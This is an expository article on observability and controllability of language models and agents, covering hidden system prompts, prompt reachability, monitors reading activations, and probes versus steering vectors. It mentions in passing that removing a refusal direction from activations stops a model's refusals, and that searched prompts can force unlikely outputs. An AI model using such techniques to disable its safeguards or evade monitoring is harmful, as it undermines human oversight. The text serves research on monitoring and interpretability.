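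The case of one token can be checked by hand. Suppose there are two equally likely hidden states, which never change, and F is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The token is 1 with probability 0.9 in the first state and 0.1 in the second, and otherwise it is 0. If +1 stands for token 1 and −1 for token 0, the best estimate of F is 0.5 plus 0.4 times the code, which gives 0.9 for token 1 and 0.1 for token 0. Its mean squared error is 0.09.

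In Chang and Mehta's sign convention, the dual's input is −0.4, which takes the dual from (1, 0), the values of F in the two states, to (0.68, 0.32). The cost is the variance of the dual's final values, 0.18² = 0.0324, plus an input term, 0.4² × 0.36 = 0.0576, where 0.36 is the variance of the coded token within either state. The total is 0.09.

For longer sequences, the best weight at each position depends on the probabilities of the hidden states there, which are what the method is meant to calculate. The *dual filter* therefore starts with a guess at these probabilities for every position, uses it to run a version of the dual backward through the sequence, gets new probabilities, and repeats. Each pass takes one probability distribution per position and returns another, which is the same data format as a transformer layer. Chang and Mehta prove that the correct probabilities are a fixed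 point, meaning a pass leaves them unchanged, but this alone doesn't guarantee that repeated passes will reach them from an arbitrary guess.

The standard forward algorithm can make predictions from a known hidden Markov model by updating the probabilities one token at a time, so the dual filter isn't needed for that. The dual filter is interesting because a procedure that resembles a transformer follows from a control problem. Chang and Mehta used 384 hidden states and sequences of 256 tokens in their numerical experiments to match the dimensions of a small transformer.

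The derivation does not show that trained transformers work this way. Chang and Mehta state that they are not modelling a transformer and that they study inference, not learning. Their method is given the transition and token probabilities, whereas a language model has to learn its parameters from text that no known hidden Markov model produced. They also point out that operations in a transformer treat past tokens symmetrically, while order is essential to a hidden Markov model. To connect the theory to a particular network, someone would have to show that the network's activations represent the probabilities of hidden states and that its layers update those probabilities as the dual filter does.

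### Why the new duals do not help to steer the original

As in the linear case, the dual's inputs are choices about how to process readings, so they don't affect the original system. The hidden machine in Kim and Mehta's model has no control input, although its dual may be controllable. Similarly, the dual filter's inputs are weights on tokens that have already arrived, not prompts that could change the next one.

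The dual can also be much larger than the original system. For a system with n on–off variables, a function of the state has 2ⁿ values, one for each possible state, so 20 variables require about a million numbers. If the state varies continuously, the dual usually has infinitely many dimensions.

Lifting the original system can change its controllability, even though the inputs are still the real ones. In the system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), an input can take x from any number to any other in one step. But if the state is a probability distribution over x, an input chosen in advance shifts the whole distribution without changing its shape. Someone who knows only that x is equally likely to be −1 or 1 can't choose an input that is certain to bring x to zero without first using a sensor that distinguishes the two values.

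## Language models and agents as dynamical systems

We have to choose a language model's state before we can ask whether the model is observable. The state must hold enough information about the past to predict the model's behaviour from its future inputs. A language model computes the probabilities of the next token from its weights, which stay constant in ordinary use, and its *context*, the stretch of tokens it can process at once. The context can therefore serve as the state. If the software picks tokens at random, the state determines only the probabilities of later tokens.

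The state doesn't have to include the activations, because the model can recalculate them from the context. A state described by activations generally has to include those at every position, since the model uses all of them to produce the next token. *Chaos in reason* (2026), which applies chaos theory to a language model, concludes that a single vector of activations can't adequately represent the state. It compares language models to delay systems, whose next step depends on a window of past states.

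Researchers define a language model's state in different ways. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the last c tokens. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) uses the whole sequence of tokens, which grows by one token at every step. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations and calls the model's latest reply the state. But in its equations the next reply depends on all the earlier replies and inputs, so the state in Kalman's sense is the whole conversation.

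An agent's state includes more than its context. Suppose an agent saves a customer's address to a file at step 3 and reads the file at step 40, after the text of step 3 has left its context. Two copies of the agent with the same context at step 39 but different addresses in the file will behave differently at step 41, so the file is part of the state.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, list six components for an agent that controls a physical system: the physical state, the agent's memory, its adjustable parameters, the controller it is currently using, the arrangement of its workflow and its goal. They treat tool results and messages from people or other agents as signals, not as part of the state. That works for a calculator, which always gives the same output for the same input. But a database the agent can write to has its own memory, as do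 other agents, so we must either include that memory in the state or treat everything they return as outside input that the monitor has to record. Eslami and Yu also allow for slow tools, in which case the state must include any pending requests. They use their framework to study stability but not observability.

Whether a monitor can determine the state depends on both the choice of state and what the monitor sees:

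| State | What the monitor sees | Can the monitor determine the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | the prompt and every later token | yes, at once |
| Context | only the tokens that the model generates | yes, once those tokens fill the context |
| Context that includes hidden instructions | the user's prompt and the replies | often not |
| Context and files | every token since a start with known files | yes, if only the agent changes the files and the log shows every change |
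| Context and files shared with other agents | one agent's tokens | not the parts that other agents have changed since it last read them |

### Models with and without hidden instructions

Liu and colleagues describe their analysis as the first to treat the observability of language models as dynamical systems. (The "feelings" of their title are sequences of activations that an outsider can't infer from the text. They use the word partly in jest and do not claim that models are sentient.) At each step, every token in the window moves one place to the left, the oldest drops out, and the model's new token takes the last place:

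x₁(t+1) = x₂(t), ..., x_c₋₁(t+1) = x_c(t)

x_c(t+1) = π(φ(x(t)))

Here φ is the network, which scores every possible token, and π is the rule that picks a token from the scores. Shifting the window is linear, and all the nonlinearity is in the feedback from the window to the new token.

Their first theorem states that an observer can reconstruct the last t tokens of the window after t steps, and the whole window after c steps. Suppose the window holds three tokens and starts with "the old red", which the observer can't see. If the model then writes "car drove away", those three words fill the window. The observer knows the present state exactly but may never learn the initial one. The model is therefore constructible but not necessarily observable. It is observable if the output includes the initial context, as when a user types the prompt and can see all of it.

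The proof uses no property of φ, so the theorem holds for any program that writes its visible output into a sliding window. It therefore gives no information about what a trained network does with the text. With a window of 200,000 tokens, an observer who did not see the initial context must wait for the model to write 200,000 tokens before the guarantee applies.

A second theorem shows that some models that feed vectors back to themselves instead of tokens are neither observable nor constructible. Because the first theorem allows any deterministic feedback, the second can hold only if the observer doesn't see what the model feeds back. The proof relies on this hidden feedback, which lets the visible output stay constant while the contents of the window differ. The theorem shows that such models can exist, but not that a trained model would behave this way. Withholding the reasoning that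 a model writes before its answer can have a similar effect, because those tokens become a hidden part of the state.

Most deployed models also receive a *system prompt*, instructions that a provider or developer places before the user's text. The software keeps these instructions at the front of the window, so new tokens never push them out and the first theorem no longer applies. Liu and colleagues tested whether the replies reveal the hidden system prompt. They ran the model with each of a set of candidate system prompts on the same user prompt and counted how many candidates produced exactly the same text. If no two candidates produce the same text, the model is observable for that user prompt.

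The user prompts were sentences from a collection of film reviews, and the model always picked the highest-scoring token. The following table shows the largest group as a share of all candidates.

| Hidden part | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| one fixed token | 35% | 20% |
| a fixed vector, the average of 10 random tokens | 70% | 15% |
| a vector that changes with the model's last output, by one of 20 possible rules | 80% | 30% |

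The first row had 100 candidates for the hidden token. Even after 100 tokens of output, a user who saw GPT-2's most ambiguous reply could not tell which of about 35 candidates was the hidden one. This is partly because picking the highest-scoring token discards information. Two system prompts may produce slightly different scores but the same words, so a monitor with access to the scores can distinguish more prompts.

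The input affects how much can be observed, just as a vehicle's heading shows only when it moves. Liu and colleagues searched for the user prompt that best separates the hidden tokens. On GPT-2, with 1,000 candidates, this reduced the largest group that could not be told apart to about 1% of the candidates, but not to a single one.

The provider, who wrote the system prompt, can see the part of the state that the user can't, and can choose among activations that look the same to the user. Liu and colleagues add that this doesn't make the model controllable, because no one has shown that system prompts can produce every pattern of activations.

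These percentages are early results from old models, GPT-2 (2019) and LLaMA 2 (2023), and the hidden part was only one token long. Real system prompts are much longer, and developers now train models to follow them, so two prompts with different instructions probably produce different text more often than two random tokens do. Users also rarely need the exact wording. They may only want to know whether the hidden instructions include recommending a certain product, which is a question of functional observability that the experiment did not measure.

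### What a prompt can make a model write

Bhargava and colleagues studied the controllability of language models. At each step, either the user or the model adds a token to the sequence. An output is *reachable* from a given text if some added prompt makes the model produce it, excluding the trivial case in which the user writes the output directly. The model is output controllable if every output is reachable from every text. Since nobody can check every sequence, they define a statistical version, in which a model is k-ε controllable on a set of examples if at most a fraction ε of the desired outputs are unreachable with prompts of at most k tokens.

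They prove a limit for self-attention, the part of a transformer in which tokens exchange information. Self-attention gives each position a weighted average of vectors calculated from the tokens. Suppose some of the tokens are fixed and a user adds k more. To produce a desired output vector, the added tokens must cancel whatever part of the fixed tokens' contribution is perpendicular to it. Let dᵢ be the length of this perpendicular part at position i before the user adds anything. The output is unreachable if, at any position,

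dᵢ > kγᵢ, where γᵢ = (e^α/gᵢ)σM

M is the maximum allowed length of an added token's vector, and σ is the most that the layer can stretch it. The number gᵢ is position i's total attention to the fixed tokens before normalization, and e^α is the most attention it could give to an added token. If dᵢ is 3 and each added token can cancel at most 0.5, a prompt needs at least six tokens to work, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that six are enough.

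The bound covers a single self-attention layer, and whether a similar result holds for a complete transformer is an open question. The bound may also exclude very little because it depends on e^α, which is already about 148 when α is 5.

For complete models, Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts by computer. They used Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, put the prompt before a passage from Wikipedia and tried to make the model produce one chosen token next. With prompts of up to 10 tokens:

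- They reached the token that actually came next in the passage more than 97% of the time, in 5,000 examples with passages of 8 to 32 tokens.
- They reached the 75 tokens that the model itself considered most likely at least 85% of the time, using 25 passages.
- They reached only 46% of targets on Falcon-7b when they drew them evenly from the whole range, from most to least likely.

In the last experiment, the unlikely tokens for which the search found a prompt did not need longer prompts than likely ones. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely tokens into the most likely one. These figures are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. However, making a model produce one token is much easier than controlling a paragraph or a series of actions.

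*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reviews a proof by Soatto and colleagues that any meaningful output is reachable in theory, but objects that the probability of reaching some outputs may be negligible in practice.

Cheng and colleagues' work at Apple deals with this by asking what a typical set of prompts can reach. Instead of exact words, they control a measured property of the reply, such as its length or how formal it is. They divide the possible values into N bins, sample m prompts and record which bins the replies fall into. If a bin has a probability of at least p, all m samples miss it with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. Adding this up over the bins gives the number of samples needed to find all such bins with confidence 1 − δ:

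m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

In addition, m must be at least N. With 10 bins, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, 104 samples are enough. The formula requires no knowledge of the model, so it applies to both GPT-2 and a current model behind an interface.

A system is controllable on a set of values if it can reach all of them from every starting text. Cheng and colleagues tested language models and image generators and found them seldom controllable, even on simple tasks. The results varied widely between models, tasks and settings.

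This result is compatible with the 97% that Bhargava and colleagues reported because the tests differ. Bhargava and colleagues searched for one prompt that works for one passage, while Cheng and colleagues sampled prompts and required success from every starting text. Cheng and colleagues' guarantee therefore depends on which prompts they sample. Their estimate will usually miss an output that only one prompt in a million produces, although someone who searches for that prompt may find it. Sampling is suited to testing whether ordinary users can adjust a model's tone, but searching is more appropriate for testing whether an attacker could make the model write something dangerous.

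None of these results uses duality, so a high score for reachability says nothing about how well a user can infer a hidden prompt.

### State-space layers

Some language models contain linear systems. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) identifies *state-space models* as the place where engineers can analyse controllability and observability inside a model. These models replace self-attention with layers that carry a hidden state from one token to the next. In the simpler designs, each layer contains an LTI system that takes its input from the layer below and passes its output to the layer above. The system's matrices stay constant after training, so the rank tests, Gramians and duality theorem apply to it without approximation.

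*The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (Chahine, Rus and colleagues, 2025) uses Gramians to make such layers smaller. A part of the state is worth keeping only if the inputs affect it and it affects the outputs. Let P be the controllability Gramian and Q the observability Gramian, both summed over infinitely many steps. The square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ are the *Hankel singular values*, which measure both effects together.

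When the state is a single number, with x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) and y(t) = cx(t), the Gramians are P = b²/(1 − a²) and Q = c²/(1 − a²), so the Hankel singular value is |bc|/(1 − a²). Suppose a layer has two separate channels like this. The first has a = 0.9 and b = c = 1, so its Hankel singular value is 5.3. The second has a = 0.5, b = 0.1 and c = 1, so its value is 0.13. If we measure the second state in units a thousand times smaller, b becomes 100 and c becomes 0.001. The state then looks easy to steer and hard to observe, but its Hankel singular value is still 0.13. Hankel singular values don't depend on the choice of coordinates, while the entries of a Gramian do.

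*Balanced truncation* changes the coordinates so that the two Gramians are equal and diagonal, then discards the directions with the smallest diagonal values. The resulting error is at most the size of the input multiplied by twice the sum of the discarded values. Dropping the second channel therefore causes an error of at most 0.27 times the size of the input. For comparison, a constant input of 1 would make that channel's output settle at 0.2.

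Chahine and colleagues apply this procedure several times early in training. They report that models shrunk in this way perform better than models trained at the small size from the start. The method assumes that directions which matter little early in training won't become important later. They observed this in experiments but could not prove it.

The dual of a layer has the same two Gramians with their roles swapped, so it has the same Hankel singular values. But "observable" refers to the layer's own output, which passes through nonlinear functions and further layers before it affects any text. The error bound covers one linear system, not the whole model. A monitor that reads only the text therefore can't rely on the layer's observability or on the error bound.

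Mamba, a state-space design, departs further from the linear theory. According to *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, its matrices depend on the current token so that the layer can retain some tokens and quickly forget others. The matrices therefore change at every step, and doubling the input does not double the output.

A Mamba layer's matrices depend on its inputs, which affects observability and controllability differently. If a monitor has recorded the inputs, the matrices at each step are known, and the outputs depend linearly on the initial hidden state. The Gramian for a time-varying system then gives an exact test of observability for that sequence of tokens. If a token makes the layer erase its state, for example, no later output can reveal what the state was. The matching test of controllability is not exact, because choosing different inputs also changes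 the matrices. A dual built from the recorded matrices therefore correctly describes what the outputs reveal, but not what other inputs would do.

*Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* calculates an "influence score" for each token from the recorded matrices. The score combines how strongly the token enters the hidden state, how long its effect persists and how much it affects the outputs. It doesn't account for how a different token would have changed the matrices. In three Mamba models, recent tokens scored higher than earlier ones, and the middle and late layers had most of the influence. *X-VMamba* (2025) applies a similar score to image models. Its faster version uses the formula b²/(1 − a²) for each part of the state, which works only if the matrix A is diagonal.

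*Observability conditions for neural state-space models* (2025) gives conditions under which the outputs of state-space models such as Mamba determine the initial hidden state. That state is usually zero, and anyone with the weights and the tokens can calculate every later state by running the model. The conditions matter more for a monitor that starts partway through a conversation.

### Gramians of a linearized network

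Other networks don't come with matrices A, B and C, but we can get these by linearizing the network around a particular input. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) does this for small feedforward networks, which process an input in a fixed series of layers. The state is the activations of all the hidden layers together. B contains the effect of a small change in the input on each activation, C contains the direct effect of each activation on the output, and A is zero. The Gramians are therefore BBᵀ and CᵀC.

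One of his examples has one input, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. At an input of 0.5, the entries of B are 0.740 and −0.238 for the first layer and 0.464 and 0.073 for the second, so the first neuron responds most strongly to the input. But both neurons in the first layer have zero observability, because only the second layer connects directly to the output, and setting A to zero removes the connection between the layers. These scores are misleading, since all of the network's information about the input passes through those two neurons.

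A better approach treats depth as time. Each layer is one step, and the matrix A(t) describes how a small change in one layer affects the next. The observability of a layer then includes its effects through all the later layers. To calculate these effects, one starts at the output and multiplies by the transposed matrices, from the last layer back to the first. This is the dual system run backward, and it is also *backpropagation*, the standard method of calculating gradients in training. Duality therefore applies to a linearized network, and people who train networks use it routinely. Islam and Bhadani also use duality for networks in continuous time, proving the observability test by applying the controllability test to the dual.

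*Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) estimates each layer's controllability from the activations that a set of examples produces, and its observability from the effect of the layer's activations on the output. The resulting ranks proved useful for compressing networks, but the paper describes them as empirical estimates and gives no general error bound like the one for balanced truncation of a linear system. The observability calculation also takes a lot of computation when a network has many outputs, and a language model has one for every token in its vocabulary.

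All these results hold only near the tested inputs. Moon found that when neurons *saturate*, meaning they stop responding to further changes in their input, controllability falls and different neurons become the most important. Language models pose a further problem because linearization describes small changes, but a user can only replace one token with another, which may be a large change. A direction that appears unreachable near one prompt may be easy to reach with a different prompt.

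### Reading every activation

A company that runs its own model can record everything the network computes. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) presents software for doing this while a model is in use, and argues that prompts and final outputs are no longer enough to detect risks. In the linear theory, such a monitor has C = I, so a single reading gives the whole state and the network is trivially observable. But an agent's state also includes files it has not yet read back, which do not appear in the current activations.

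The context can be identified with much less than full access. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, different prompts almost always produce different activations at the last token. The proof resembles the earlier argument that a randomly chosen sensor almost always makes the cart observable. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is either zero for all weights or nonzero for almost all of them. So if one set of weights gives the two prompts different activations, almost all weights do. Training by gradient descent doesn't change this. The exceptions include models that give two tokens identical vectors, and *quantized* models, which round their numbers to save memory.

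Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the activations that different prompts produce in six language models, and found no two identical in billions of comparisons. Their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the activations at every position of one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the activations at that position, then uses that token to find the second, and so on. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 5 million trials, whereas trying every possible prompt would take 50,000¹⁰⁰. The algorithm requires the model's weights. Recovering the prompt from the last position alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

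The injectivity result can be consistent with *Chaos in reason*, which found a single vector inadequate as a state, because two vectors can differ by too little to be useful. Injectivity, like the rank test, is a yes-or-no property, and small errors can matter. Liu and colleagues define two texts as having the same meaning if they produce the same activations. If different prompts almost never produce exactly the same activations, a practical definition has to allow for small differences.

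*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that language models are invertible only if we restrict the inputs, for instance to sequences of actual tokens. If we allow arbitrary vectors, very different inputs can produce nearly the same output.

Recovering the prompt matters for privacy because anyone who obtains stored activations may be able to reconstruct what a user wrote. But it doesn't help a monitor that already has the prompt. That monitor has to determine other things, such as whether the agent believes a file is a backup, or whether it intends to delete the file.

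The engineer who wrote the cart's equations decided that the first number is the position, but nobody assigned meanings to a language model's activations, which acquired whatever roles they have during training. We can test for functional observability, which is whether the readings determine a quantity z = Fx, only if we already know F. With every activation available, we can calculate any function of the network's state, including the one that corresponds to an intention to delete the file, if there is one, but we first have to find that function. Similarly, someone who copied the entire memory of a computer playing chess would have its complete state but could not say which side was winning without knowing how the program stores the board. Researchers train probes to find such functions in language models, using examples whose answers they already know.

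## Reading a concept from activations and changing it

A linear probe is a covector, and a steering vector is a vector. If h is the column of activations at one layer and w is the probe's row of weights, the probe's score is wh, usually plus a constant. A steering vector v changes h to h + v. Computers store both as lists of numbers of the same length, which makes it easy to train a probe and then add its weights to the activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that steering methods often reuse probes this way.

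Reusing a probe as a steering vector means transposing a row into a column, and the result depends on the coordinates, as Kalman warned. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, apply this point to language models. In new coordinates h′ = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w becomes wA⁻¹. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting probes into steering vectors is consistent with every such change of coordinates, except the useless rule that turns every probe into zero.

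Converting a probe into a steering vector therefore requires an *inner product*, a rule that assigns a number to each pair of vectors and so defines lengths and angles. With the ordinary dot product, the conversion is a transpose. A different inner product generally turns the same probe into a different steering vector. It also changes the *cosine* between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

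In some parts of a transformer, these angles are arbitrary. Self-attention compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors by taking their dot products. Yao and colleagues point out that multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by the inverse of its transpose can change the angles between queries without changing the model's output. This transformation doesn't affect the *residual stream*, the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer, where people usually probe and steer.

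### The best detector and the mean difference

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and only some texts contain a concept. On average, the activations are higher by (1, 5) when the concept is present. Within each group of texts, with or without the concept, the activations vary independently, with variances of 1 and 25.

The mean difference (1, 5) is an obvious steering vector, because adding it moves the average activations of texts without the concept to those of texts with it. The best linear detector divides each difference by the variance of that activation, which gives (1/1, 5/25) = (1, 0.2). The second activation changes five times as much as the first but is also five times as noisy, so the two are equally informative. The cosine between the detector and the mean difference is

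(1 × 1 + 5 × 0.2) / (√26 × √1.04) = 2/5.2 ≈ 0.38

which corresponds to an angle of about 67 degrees. If the noise is Gaussian, the detector gives a random text with the concept a higher score than a random text without it 84% of the time. Using the mean difference as a detector lowers this to 77%.

Adding the mean difference, (1, 5), raises the detector's score by 2. Adding (1.92, 0.38), which lies along the detector's own direction, raises it by the same amount, but the two changes can affect the later layers differently. If those layers respond only to the second activation, the change along the detector's direction has less than a tenth of the effect of the mean difference. If they respond only to the first, it has almost twice the effect. For a small steering vector v, the effect on some quantity in the output is gv, where the covector g is the gradient of that quantity that backpropagation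 calculates. We can't calculate g from the means and variances of the two groups.

The cosine of 0.38 also depends on the units. If we measure the second activation in units five times as large, the mean difference becomes (1, 1), both variances become 1, and the best detector is also (1, 1). The cosine is now 1, although the network and the texts are the same. An inner product that divides by the variances would also have made the two directions agree in the original units.

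### The causal inner product

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that language models represent high-level concepts, such as whether a text is in French or English, as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions of it. The first is that pairs of words that differ only in the concept differ by vectors that point the same way. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. They then work out how the three are related at the model's final step.

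At that step, the model has turned the context x into a vector λ(x) and has a fixed vector γ(y) for each word y. The probability that the next word is y is proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)). If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by (A⁻¹)ᵀ, the probabilities stay the same. Training depends only on these probabilities, so it does not single out any one inner product.

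Suppose the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" points in the same direction, γ̄, as the difference between "woman" and "man", and likewise for every such pair. Park and colleagues prove that γ̄ then works as a probe on the context. If the next word must be either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are a positive multiple of λ(x)ᵀγ̄. A steering vector for the same concept must increase this quantity without changing the probe score of any concept that can vary independently of it, such as the language of the text.

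For example, suppose the probe for gender is (1, 0) and the probe for language is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the context vector raises both scores by 1, so the model becomes more likely to write "queen" instead of "king" but also more likely to switch to French. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the language score unchanged. So in these coordinates, the correct steering vector for gender differs from the transposed probe.

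A *causal inner product* is one that makes the probes for concepts that can vary independently perpendicular. Park and colleagues prove that it converts each concept's probe into that concept's steering vector. In the example, it corresponds to the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), which converts the probe (1, 0) into the steering vector (1, −1).

This theorem has strong assumptions. A causal inner product has to exist, and each concept needs enough other concepts that can vary independently of it for their probes together to span the whole space. To estimate the inner product from a model's word vectors, Park and colleagues also assume that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, its values for two such concepts are uncorrelated. Knowing that a random word is French, for instance, should tell us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Even with this assumption,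 one positive number per dimension remains undetermined. They set all of these numbers to 1, which gives the formula

λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄

where λ̄ is the steering vector and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. They say that they have no principle for preferring this choice.

They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, pairs of words that differ in the concept aligned with a common direction much better than random pairs did. A direction calculated from pairs of French and Spanish words also separated French from Spanish passages on Wikipedia, but the male–female direction did not. When they converted the male–female direction into a steering vector and added more of it after the text "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word.

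*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critical commentary, argues that the perpendicular directions reported in this research occur almost everywhere, including where they should not. This is a serious objection to using perpendicularity as evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. The objection doesn't affect the proofs, and the steering results don't rest on perpendicularity alone. The commentary also covers *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by Park et al. that extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and tests it on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

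The theory's main limitation for monitoring is that it covers only the last step before the model picks a word. Park and colleagues do not address the intermediate layers, where researchers usually place probes and steering vectors. No formula as simple as exp(λᵀγ) connects the activations in those layers to the output.

### An analogy to duality

**Experiments that compare probing with steering are analogous to the duality theorem, but they do not test it.** The theorem relates a linear system to its dual, whereas a steering vector acts on the original network. A probe that works but whose direction fails to steer therefore does not contradict the theorem, and the theorem does not explain why both sometimes succeed. The exception described earlier is a system that is a copy of its own dual, but no one has shown that a language model is such a system.

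Linear theory suggests why probing and steering can give different results for the same direction. A probe at a middle layer works if the input text affects the activations in a consistent way, and steering works if changes in the activations affect the output. The Hankel singular values of a state-space layer combine these two requirements, but a direction can meet one without the other. For instance, a network might encode that a name is unfamiliar but not use that information in later layers. A probe would detect it, but adding the corresponding vector would not change the output.

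### Directions that detect and steer

In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) report that directions found by training detectors can also steer a model towards a wide range of concepts. At every layer, they train a nonlinear predictor to detect a concept from the activations at the last token. They then calculate the predictor's gradient at each training example and use these gradients to find the direction to which its predictions are most sensitive. To detect the concept, they combine readings along such directions from all layers. To steer the model, they add one direction per layer to the activations at every token.

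On a benchmark of hallucinated answers, their detector was 93.8% accurate with the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, while OpenAI's GPT-4o was 65.2% accurate when asked to judge the same answers. They report that steering worked for human languages, programming languages, Shakespearean English, dishonesty and combinations of these. They need as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept.

These results show that training a detector can be a good way to find a steering vector, but not that the most accurate detector gives the best steering vector. The most accurate detectors combined several layers, whereas the steering vectors act separately at each layer. A gradient is also a covector, so adding it to the activations relies on the dot product to turn it into a vector. Beaglehole and colleagues also use different steering strengths for different concepts and models, so their success shows that some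 strength works, not that the detector's score predicts how much the output will change.

Refusal is an earlier, well-known case. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that the mean difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts controls whether a model refuses. Removing the direction of this difference from the activations stops refusals. Yao and colleagues observe that the original study both added and removed the difference, and that its length affects the result when it is added, while only its direction matters when it is removed. Removal also uses the same list of numbers as both a covector, to measure how much of the direction is present, and a vector, to subtract that amount.

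### Made-up countries

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, looked for a case where detection and steering diverge. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" about 50 made-up entities and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe gave every made-up entity a higher score than every real one, but the model still usually invented answers about the made-up ones.

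Adding the mean difference between the two groups made the model refuse less often, so it invented more answers. Galeone and colleagues so also built directions by hand from the output weights, the rows of numbers that turn the last activations into a score for each token. Their detection direction is the average row for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", minus the average row for confident ones such as "Paris". In a larger test with 100 made-up entities, adding this direction cut the share of invented answers from about 70% to 40%, without making the model refuse any of 50 questions about real entities.

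Galeone and colleagues computed their refusal direction from the rows for words such as "cannot" and "No", minus the rows for words such as "Yes". Its cosine was 0.12 with the hand-built detection direction and −0.06 with the mean difference. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, random directions typically have cosines of about ±0.02. The cosine with the detection direction stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models, which they interpret as a stable sign that models separate detection from action.

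The choice of words could explain much of the cosine of 0.12. Both directions favour "I" and disfavour "The", while the detection direction favours "It" and the refusal direction disfavours it. Each word's weight has size 1/5 in the detection direction and 1/4 in the refusal direction. If the rows for all the words were perpendicular and had length 1, the dot product would be (1 + 1 − 1)/20 = 0.05, the directions would have lengths √0.4 and √0.5, and their cosine would be 0.05/√0.2, or about 0.11. Real rows are not exactly perpendicular, so this is only an estimate. Both directions are also built from output rows, so the comparison is between two covectors, not between a detector and a vector that arises naturally in the activations.

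The steering results are better evidence of a gap than the cosines are. The mean difference separated real from made-up entities perfectly, but steering with it pushed the model the wrong way. When Galeone and colleagues removed the hand-built detection direction from the activations, the model's next-word prediction for "Norlandia" hardly changed, as we would expect if the later layers made little use of the information.

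Galeone and colleagues also conclude that the cosine can't predict whether a behaviour is steerable. Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20 and refused every question about a made-up entity. In a contrasting case, a single direction both detects and controls whether Gemma puts code-block marks around its answers. They built this direction from the output rows of the two competing tokens, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 eliminates the marks. A mean-difference direction for the same behaviour was almost perpendicular to it. The direction that worked acts directly on the scores of the two tokens, so the method may not work for behaviour that depends on many steps of calculation.

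They then turned the hand-built detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. Compared with no steering, the rotated direction raised refusals on new questions from 40% to 73% for obviously made-up entities and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, and the model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. The rotation itself may have contributed little to this improvement, because in an earlier trial with 20 made-up entities, the model refused 17 with the original direction and 18 with the rotated one.

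### From the detector to the mean difference

Instead of comparing two fixed directions, Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole family that runs between the best detector and the mean difference. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations within each group and Δμ for the mean difference, the family is

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

In the two-activation example, λ = 0 gives the detector (1, 0.2). Setting λ to 13, the average of the two variances, gives the direction (1, 1.84), which has a cosine of 0.96 with the mean difference. As λ grows further, the direction approaches the mean difference, (1, 5).

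They studied truthfulness and sentiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness they used true and false answers to a set of questions, and for sentiment they used positive and negative reviews. A larger push can have a larger effect simply because it disrupts the model more, so they compared all directions using pushes that caused the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's predictions on unrelated sentences.

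In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best with λ close to the average variance. At that λ, a random example with the concept scored above a random one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. The strongest steering directions had a λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance, so they were much closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten different depths, the best steering direction had a λ at least as large as the best probe's in 59 of 60 cases.

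How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction near the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and some intermediate directions steered 27–56% better. But in the sentiment experiments, the probe read longer passages of the reviews than were used for steering. When the texts matched, the advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The best probe was still not the best steering direction in any of the six combinations.

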